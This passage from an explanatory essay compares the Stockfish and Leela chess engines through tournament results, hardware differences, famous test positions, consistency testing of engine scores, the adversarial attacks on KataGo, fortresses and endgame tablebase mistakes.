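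The history on Chess.com is similar. Leela won one of the site's championships in 2019. Stockfish won the next with 82.5 points out of 150 to Leela's 81, although Leela won four of their head-to-head games and lost three (*Stockfish Strikes Back, Tops Lc0 In Computer Chess Championship*). In the spring of 2020 Leela won a 200-game final 106–94 (Doggers, *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*). Only 26 of those games had a winner, so Leela must have won 19 and lost 7. By March 2024 Stockfish was the clear winner of the site's rapid event and beat Leela in a Classical Cup match with 9.5 points out of 16, according to AndrewGrantEthereal, who posts the results there.

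Leela has still beaten the network version of Stockfish in some smaller events. It won the TCEC Cup final of January 2023 by two wins to one, with 13 draws, and finished first in two of TCEC's Swiss tournaments in 2024. In the second, it scored 15.5 out of 22, a point more than Stockfish 17, according to Chessdom. The two engines tied their match against each other, but Stockfish dropped points against weaker opponents.

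Leela did not reach the Superfinal of Season 29, which ended in April 2026. Stockfish won that match 59–41 against Reckless, a relative newcomer. Leela had scored 50 percent against Stockfish in the league stage, as Jouni Uski noted in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), though Uri Blass answered that there were too few games for the result to count. Stockfish and Leela most recently met in a final in the TCEC Cup of November 2026, which Stockfish won with five wins, 15 draws and four losses.

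An engine that maximises over a learned evaluator can therefore stay at the top for six years against one that averages. The long games make this more impressive, because a longer search has more chances to find leaves that the evaluator overrates. At TCEC in early 2021, Stockfish searched about 150 million positions a second, or some 18 billion in a two-minute search. But these finals, like AlphaZero's matches, compare whole engines, so maximising may still weaken Stockfish in ways that its other advantages make up for.

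### Different speeds and different machines

The largest of those advantages is speed. In the TCEC Cup final of early 2021, Leela searched an average of about 140,000 positions a second, and Stockfish searched roughly 1,084 times as many (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021, *Chess AI*).

The earlier estimate for an older Leela network was that one of its evaluations takes 80,000 times as much arithmetic as one of NNUE's. At that ratio, Leela does about 75 times as much arithmetic per second as Stockfish. Which engine has the better hardware depends on whether you count positions or arithmetic. Running both on the same machine wouldn't be a fair test either, because Leela is slow on a CPU and Stockfish doesn't benefit from a GPU.

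TCEC has changed its machines several times. In Seasons 23 to 26, Leela ran on two A100 GPUs. According to Chessdom, since Season 28 it has had eight RTX 5090s, with about twelve times as many processing cores, while the CPU engines have 256 cores. *CCC has serious hardware update!* (Uski, 2020) lists 128 CPU cores and two A100s for Chess.com's machines in late 2020.

Engine fans often argue about how much hardware affects these results. Uski, in *Lzero is number 5. engine?*, pointed out that Leela was only fifth on Chess.com, whereas at TCEC it ran ten times as fast. He estimated that going from 128 to 256 CPU cores adds only one or two Elo. Another user called the comparison "apples and oranges". In the thread on the 2026 final, someone likened giving Leela so much GPU power to "tying a rocket to a horse".

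Leela scored 41.5 in Season 27 with the old GPUs and 42.5 in Season 28 with the new ones, so a twelvefold increase in GPU cores didn't noticeably close the gap. This is weak evidence that Leela lacked more than hardware, because both engines had changed between the seasons and Stockfish's machine had also improved. Leela's low places around the turn of 2026 are also weak evidence of its strength. Uski drew attention to them in *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, and Andrew Grant replied that Chess.com had used a faulty build of Leela and would replay the event.

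Unlike Stockfish's network, Leela's also proposes moves. In the experiments that compared two backup rules in one engine, averaging did better mainly when the engine had a policy network. Leela's search may therefore suit its network very well and still lose to an engine a thousand times faster. Stockfish's network has also learned from Leela's evaluations, which account for some of Stockfish's strength.

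Leela's search also no longer uses the plain average that AlphaZero's did. Its settings for the 2024 final enabled "uncertainty weighting" with a negative exponent, which presumably gives less weight to more uncertain scores. If so, Leela makes a correction much like the one Smith and Winkler recommend for noisy estimates.

The choice of openings could matter too. TCEC acknowledges that neural-network engines tend to explore little in training the lines they evaluate as inferior, and the set openings force them to play such lines. That may hurt Leela, which learned from its own games, more than Stockfish. But the openings can't be the whole explanation, because Stockfish has won all ten finals against Leela since late 2020 in TCEC's Fischer random events, where the starting arrangement of the pieces is random.

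AllieStein, which combined the Allie engine with a Leela-style network, came closer than any other TCEC finalist to providing a fair test of the backup rule. It beat Leela in the July 2020 Cup final, but with only one win and three draws, and its search differed from Leela's in other ways besides the backup rule.

### Plaskett's puzzle

Maharaj and colleagues compared the two engines on one very hard position. The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created it in 1970, and the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White begins with two knight checks, then checks with the bishop and lets Black take the knight. The solution also involves promoting pawns to pieces other than a queen. In a corrected version, White forces mate in 15 moves.

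On an ordinary desktop processor, Stockfish 14 misjudged the original position at first. After 77 seconds it scored White at −2.84, and the winning move was not among its top five. After 18 minutes it scored that move at +3.99. In the corrected version of the position, Stockfish found the forced mate after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions in 24 minutes.

Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. Based on speeds at TCEC, that is 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish used. Leela scored the winning move at −5.60 and ranked another move higher, at −4.67.

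The number of visits to each move shows why. Leela's policy network gave the winning check a probability of 7.4 percent and a tempting knight capture 15.8 percent. The search then spent 92.5 percent of its visits on the capture and only 7.4 percent, about 4.4 million, on the check. When Maharaj and colleagues played the check for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, so it may have been only about a million short. (This is a rough comparison, because a search that starts one move later distributes its visits differently.)

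From that same position, Stockfish needed to search about 500 million positions, ninety times as many as Leela. At their TCEC speeds, these searches would take Stockfish about three seconds and Leela about 39. Leela searches more selectively, but not by enough to make up for its slower speed.

Maharaj and colleagues attribute Stockfish's delay to late move reductions: the bishop check gives up material, so it comes late in the move list and Stockfish searches it only shallowly. Leela searched the sacrifice too little because its policy network and early scores both counted against the move. Neither engine failed because of how it combined scores. As with other search traps, Leela's backup rule would have mattered only once some line reached the mate.

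The puzzle became famous for its difficulty and depends entirely on exact calculation, so it favours the faster engine. Maharaj and colleagues call for a set of such puzzles as a benchmark. Leela has also changed a lot since 2021.

### A high score that depended on one pawn

In game 8 of the Season 28 final, Stockfish, playing White, scored its position at +1.81 after 26 moves, well above the +1.0 that means a 50% chance of winning. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who examined the game in *The smallest details* (2025), thought White was only somewhat better and wanted to know where the rest of the score came from.

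Sadler first looked at human games with a similar pawn structure. In several of them, White's advantage shrank or vanished when the queens came off. When he removed the queens from the Stockfish–Leela position and let engines play it out, every game was a draw. Leela hadn't offered to exchange queens on move 28 because White's queen could sidestep the exchange and attack a weak black pawn on b6, on the far side of the board from Black's king, forcing Black's queen to go back and defend. Sadler next moved another black pawn from a5 to a7, where it protects the one on b6. White then had only a slight advantage, and the engines held the position for Black every time.

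In the game, Stockfish advanced its kingside pawns and overran Leela. Its high score seems to have been right, although it looked like an evaluation error to a strong human player. One pawn far from the main play determined how much the queens were worth, a kind of interaction that a non-linear network can represent. The +1.81 came from a deep search, however, so the network alone may not have captured the pawn's importance. In an earlier game, from Season 24, Sadler found that the position of one black pawn on h6 accounted for about two points of a +2.35 score.

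His tests use engines to evaluate an engine. At least one of the test games was between Stockfish and Torch, an alpha-beta engine from Chess.com with its own NNUE network, so both engines could have made the same error. Still, playing a position out is a better check than comparing scores, because an imaginary advantage should disappear as the game continues.

Stockfish's scores are sometimes too high. Early in the Season 27 final, two games ended in drawn fortresses with a queen against a rook, and in one of them Stockfish's score showed a win for a while, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Leela's scores can be too high as well. In game 98 Leela appeared to have a promising advantage, but Stockfish reached a drawn ending. In game 94 Stockfish's score showed a win while Leela's was close to zero. Differences that large have become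 rare in the finals, so the two engines now give similar scores in most positions, despite their very different networks and searches.

### The rest of the field

Other engines also succeed this way. Komodo, Stockfish's main rival for much of the 2010s, adopted an NNUE evaluator in late 2020 and became KomodoDragon. In 2021 it finished ahead of Stockfish in TCEC's first two Swiss tournaments, and in 2022 it took Leela's place in the Season 22 final, which Stockfish won 59.5–40.5. Berserk, Obsidian, PlentyChess, Reckless and Torch also run alpha-beta searches over NNUE networks. The first five seeds named in *CCC Classical Cup 4* are Stockfish, Obsidian, Leela, Torch and Berserk, and all but Leela maximise over a learned evaluator.

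Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* announced the end of an era when Reckless reached the 2026 final. Reckless qualified ahead of Leela because of its results against the other engines, most of which were also alpha-beta engines with NNUE. In the final, it scored 41 points against Stockfish, slightly fewer than Leela's 42.5 the year before.

These programs make it unlikely that the design works only because of some peculiarity in Stockfish's code. They aren't fully independent, however, since their programmers read each other's work and Stockfish took threat inputs from smaller engines. The trend also makes tournaments less useful for finding errors, because when most engines use the same kind of network and search, fewer opponents could exploit a shared mistake.

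## Deliberate searches for Stockfish's errors

Tournament engines play the moves they consider best, so they find positions that Stockfish misjudges only by accident. One way to search for such positions deliberately is to train an opponent to steer towards them, as researchers have done against a leading Go program. Another is to check the engine's scores directly, without playing a game, as researchers have done with Stockfish.

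### Playing to beat one engine

Stockfish has lost games to Leela in every TCEC final between them, but most of the openings in those finals favour one side, which may explain the losses. Better evidence that Stockfish can be exploited would be an opponent that beats it repeatedly but otherwise plays badly, or a human who beats it without engine help.

A brief search of research papers found attacks on Go programs but no opponent trained to beat Stockfish. According to Stockfish's documentation, the gap between the engine and humans can hardly be measured, because a person would have to play long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins. This suggests that humans very rarely draw or win, but the passage is about ratings and doesn't list attempts. The lack of reports is weak evidence that Stockfish is hard to exploit, since few people may have tried.

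Attacks on Go programs show what a serious attempt can achieve. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, uses MCTS with a learned evaluator and a policy network, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary on games against fixed copies of KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures it. It won 95.7 percent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, already enough to play much better than any human, and 72 percent when KataGo used 10 million. Human experts can copy the trick, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so its wins over KataGo don't come from being good at Go. KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially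 robust?* (2024), a new adversary still beat the network of December 2023 in 91 percent of games at 512 visits, using a different trick in which KataGo keeps giving away two stones. Another adversary, which used the ring trick, won 56 percent of its games against the network of May 2024 at 65,536 visits.

The attacks beat KataGo even though its search averages evaluations, so averaging isn't enough to protect an engine from an opponent that trains against it. If the network misjudges nearly every position that contains such a ring, more visits mostly add more scores with the same error. The attacks don't show whether minimax would do better with the same network.

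An attacker could download Stockfish and practise against an exact copy, but training an adversary would probably take a lot of computation. The adversary has to predict its victim's replies during its own search, and Wang and colleagues mainly took these from KataGo's policy network, without running KataGo's search. Stockfish has no policy network, so an adversary would have to run a Stockfish search for every reply it predicts, or train another network to imitate Stockfish. Draws are also much more common in chess than in Go. A Go player who loses a large group of stones has usually lost the game, whereas a chess engine that misjudges a position may still draw.

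### Positions that should get the same score

Checking Stockfish's scores directly requires knowing the right scores, and no examiner plays better than Stockfish. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *Metamorphic testing* avoids it by comparing two outputs. If you swap the colours of all the pieces, flip the board to match and give the other side the move, the player to move has the same chances as before. If the engine gives that player a different score, at least one of the two scores is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

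*Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023), by Manuel Méndez and colleagues, applied this idea to Stockfish 15 with more than 40,000 positions and a search depth of ten plies. Besides swapping colours, the tests flipped positions from left to right, replaced a piece with a better one (which shouldn't make the score worse) and checked whether scores stayed consistent after the recommended move. Stockfish violated each of these relations in some positions.

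Tiny differences don't matter, so the tests count two scores *x* and *y* as a violation only if

$$|x-y|>\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|}>\delta$$

The second condition excludes differences like the one between +10 and +11, where the player is winning either way. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and got almost the same numbers. Swapping colours caused a violation in 31 percent of positions with ε at a tenth of a pawn and δ at 0.05, and still did so in 10 percent with ε at a full pawn and δ at 0.5.

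However, many of the positions were endgames, checkmate problems or random arrangements of pieces, and a ten-ply search is very shallow for Stockfish. Martin and colleagues therefore tried Stockfish 16, deeper searches and positions from real games.

Greater search depth alone did not reduce violations. When Martin and colleagues searched the original positions to 15 or 20 plies, swapping colours caused violations about 7 percentage points more often, averaged over the different limits. When they used positions from real games and searched to 20 plies, the rate fell by about 8 points. On 21,000 positions from Lichess games, flipping the board from left to right caused violations in 3.4 percent of cases on average, and in almost none once ε exceeded 0.3 pawns. Stockfish 16 gave similar results. They also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case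 they found a depth beyond which the violations stopped.

In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, the difference varied erratically with search depth. At 20 plies Stockfish gave one side an advantage of 0.66, but it gave the same side 2.17 when the colours were swapped. The two scores agreed within a moderate limit at 19 and 21 plies, and they agreed at every depth from 25 to 30.

The main cause was the order in which Stockfish generates moves. Flipping the board changes this order, which changes what the search prunes or shortens. Martin and colleagues modified Stockfish so that it tried corresponding moves in the same order in both versions of a position. At ten plies, this made the scores exactly equal in 95 percent of the random positions and 64 percent of the Lichess positions that had differed. At 20 plies, it did so in only 10 and 5 percent, although about half of the differences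 shrank to less than 0.4 pawns.

Two searches would be very unlikely to agree exactly if the network scored the two versions of a position differently at the leaves. The violations at ten plies therefore mostly come from the search, and the test detects almost none of the network errors that worried Silver and colleagues. If the network overrates a position with locked pawns by 1.5, it presumably overrates the mirror image by the same amount, and Stockfish passes the test.

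Martin and colleagues conclude that the differences are a feature of modern engines, not a bug. This makes sense for the developers, because enforcing a consistent order would slow Stockfish down without making it noticeably stronger. Still, at least one of the two scores at 20 plies in the Carlsen position was wrong by 0.75 pawns or more.

### Comparing evaluators with the same amount of search

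Some consistency checks put more strain on the evaluator itself. In a position without pawns or castling, turning the board by 90 degrees makes no difference to the game, but it puts every piece on a new square and so changes the network's inputs. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used turns and reflections like this on 200,000 artificial positions with eight pieces. On 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, they swapped colours and compared the scores before and after a move, either the only legal one or the one the engine recommended. (The score should hardly change after a recommended move, since it already assumes good play.)

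The researchers tested Stockfish 15.1, which could still use its handwritten evaluator, and converted its scores to a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the number of nodes until each version scored about half the points against Leela with 400 nodes. Stockfish needed 81,000 nodes with the network and 4.1 million with the handwritten evaluator, about fifty times as many, though the paper elsewhere gives the second number as 1.4 million. They then tested the handwritten version again with only 81,000 nodes, on fewer positions. The table shows how often two scores that should match were more than 0.5 apart.

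| Check | Network, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten, millions of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Colours swapped | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Only legal move | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Board turned or reflected | 1.8% | 6.9% | 0.4% |

The first two columns use the same engine and the same number of nodes. The network is about as consistent as the handwritten evaluator in the first two checks and clearly more consistent in the other two. If alpha-beta search were especially bad at handling a network's errors, you would expect the network to be less consistent. This only modestly supports Stockfish's design, because an evaluator can be consistently wrong, and one that scored every position as 0 would pass all four checks.

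The last two columns show that a larger search removed most of the large differences with the handwritten evaluator. Fluri and colleagues took this as slight evidence that search size matters more for consistency than evaluator quality, but they didn't vary the number of nodes with the network. Stockfish would search their 81,000 nodes in about half a millisecond at the speed it reached at TCEC in 2021, so these figures don't describe it at full strength.

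Leela failed the same checks less often, but the two engines' rates aren't comparable because Stockfish reports a win as certain once it seems likely enough, which enlarges the differences between its scores. With 400 nodes, Leela's score changed by more than 0.5 after 0.03 percent of recommended moves. More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Searching eight times as many nodes reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure.

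Fluri and colleagues also searched deliberately for Leela's failures. They started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and picked those in which rotating the board 180 degrees changed Leela's score most. They then swapped pieces between these positions, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. With 1,600 nodes, random sampling found a difference above 0.5 in 0.05 percent of positions. The targeted search found such differences in 0.2 to 0.5 percent of positions, over three runs of 50,000 positions each. Random tests can therefore make an engine look safer than it is. However, the search could place pieces freely, while an opponent has to reach the position through legal moves against the engine's own play.

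### Which errors cost points

These studies count differences between scores, not points lost in games. A wrong score does harm only if it changes the engine's move and the new move changes the result of the game.

Many of the largest differences are probably harmless. In 0.4 percent of the Lichess positions, Martin and colleagues found a gap of 100 pawns or more at 20 plies. Each time, Stockfish had found a forced mate in one version of the position and missed it in the other. About 60 percent of these gaps fell below 0.4 pawns when both versions used the same move order. The rest remain unexplained, but a sample suggests that one side was far ahead in most of them. An engine that misses a mate when it is a queen ahead will usually still win later.

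One of Leela's failures was more serious because it would lose the game. In a position from a master game, Leela with 400 nodes gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0 because the move allowed a mating attack.

Stockfish can miss a short mate too, because it prunes heavily. According to Stockfish's documentation, version 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per ply on average at high depths, although a typical position has 20 to 40. At that rate, a search 50 plies deep takes about 640 million nodes. Plain minimax would find some mates at a lower depth than Stockfish does, because it skips no moves. Anyone looking for errors can collect such positions or compose new ones, as van Breukelen did with Plaskett's puzzle. But like other pruning errors, these errors tend to disappear as the search gets deeper.

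### An error that more search doesn't repair

In a fortress, extra material doesn't help the stronger side. Here is an extreme example, with White's pieces in capitals and Black's in lowercase.

```
8  . . . . k . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  p . p . p . p .
4  P p P p P p P p
3  . P . P . P . P
2  . . . . B . . .
1  R . . . K . . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

White is two rooks and a bishop ahead, worth 13 pawns by the usual count. But every pawn is blocked by an enemy pawn, and White's rooks and bishop can't get past White's own pawns. White's king can't get through either, because Black's pawns guard all the empty squares on the third rank. Black can move the king on the last three ranks for as long as necessary and ignore any piece White offers.

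A person can see this in a minute or so. A search 40 plies deep mostly finds more positions with the same pawns and the same material. As with the locked pawns earlier, they probably all get about the same wrong score, so neither backup rule removes the error, and correction history finds little to correct. The fifty-move rule will eventually make the game a draw, but from the position above this takes 100 plies. (The example only shows the mechanism. A modern network may well recognise a barrier as complete as this one.)

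When an engine with the stronger position misjudges a fortress, it usually misses a win rather than losing the game. It thinks it is winning, exchanges into the fortress, and then moves its pieces back and forth until the game is drawn. The weaker side can't take advantage of the mistake because it can't safely leave the fortress.

Failing to recognise a fortress can lose the engine a game in two ways. If it has the worse position, it may miss that a fortress would save it and choose a line that looks better but loses. If it has the better position, it may avoid the draw, as the engine in the first section did when it opened the position in front of its own king. Near the fifty-move limit, it prefers even a sacrifice that it scores at +1 to a draw. If that score is also wrong, it can lose a game that it could easily have drawn. An opponent who wants to win by exploiting fortresses would need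 this second kind of mistake, since the fortress itself only draws.

The announcement of Stockfish 18 gives no figures or test positions for its claimed improvement with fortresses. The improvement was incomplete, since the fortress that helped end the use of the small network appeared in a test game several months later. The release also fixed a rare fault in detecting draws by threefold repetition.

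### Leela's mistakes in solved endgames

Most fortresses have too many pieces for a tablebase, so nobody can count how often an engine misjudges them, but mistakes in smaller endings can be counted exactly. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021) had Leela 0.27 choose one move in every position of several endings, except positions where all legal moves lead to the same result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Unlike the consistency checks, this test measures errors that lose points against perfect play.

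Leela played first without search, choosing the move its policy network ranked highest, and then with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations per move (a simulation adds roughly one node to the tree). With search and a strong network, it made no mistakes in the three-piece endings. The table gives its mistakes in the endings where each side has a king and one other piece.

| Ending | Positions | No search | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
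|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Using 1,600 simulations reduced the number of mistakes in 20.6 million positions from 47,581 to 89, or about one in 232,000, which is very good for such a small search. Averaging over a learned evaluator clearly works well here. Stockfish's search also works well in small endings, where tablebases now add almost nothing to its results.

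The quality of the network mattered more than the search. When Haque ran the same test with a network from early in Leela's training, it made 79,991 mistakes even with 1,600 simulations, far more than the strong network made without any search.

The remaining mistakes are the most direct evidence on whether averaging makes a search safe. In some positions, the policy network alone chose a correct move, but Leela chose a wrong one at all three search sizes. Haque found that searching gives a worse result than not searching when the network's scores are badly wrong throughout the tree below a move. The average score below the correct move is too low, so the search shifts its visits to other moves. Further visits can correct that average only if they reach positions that the network scores properly.
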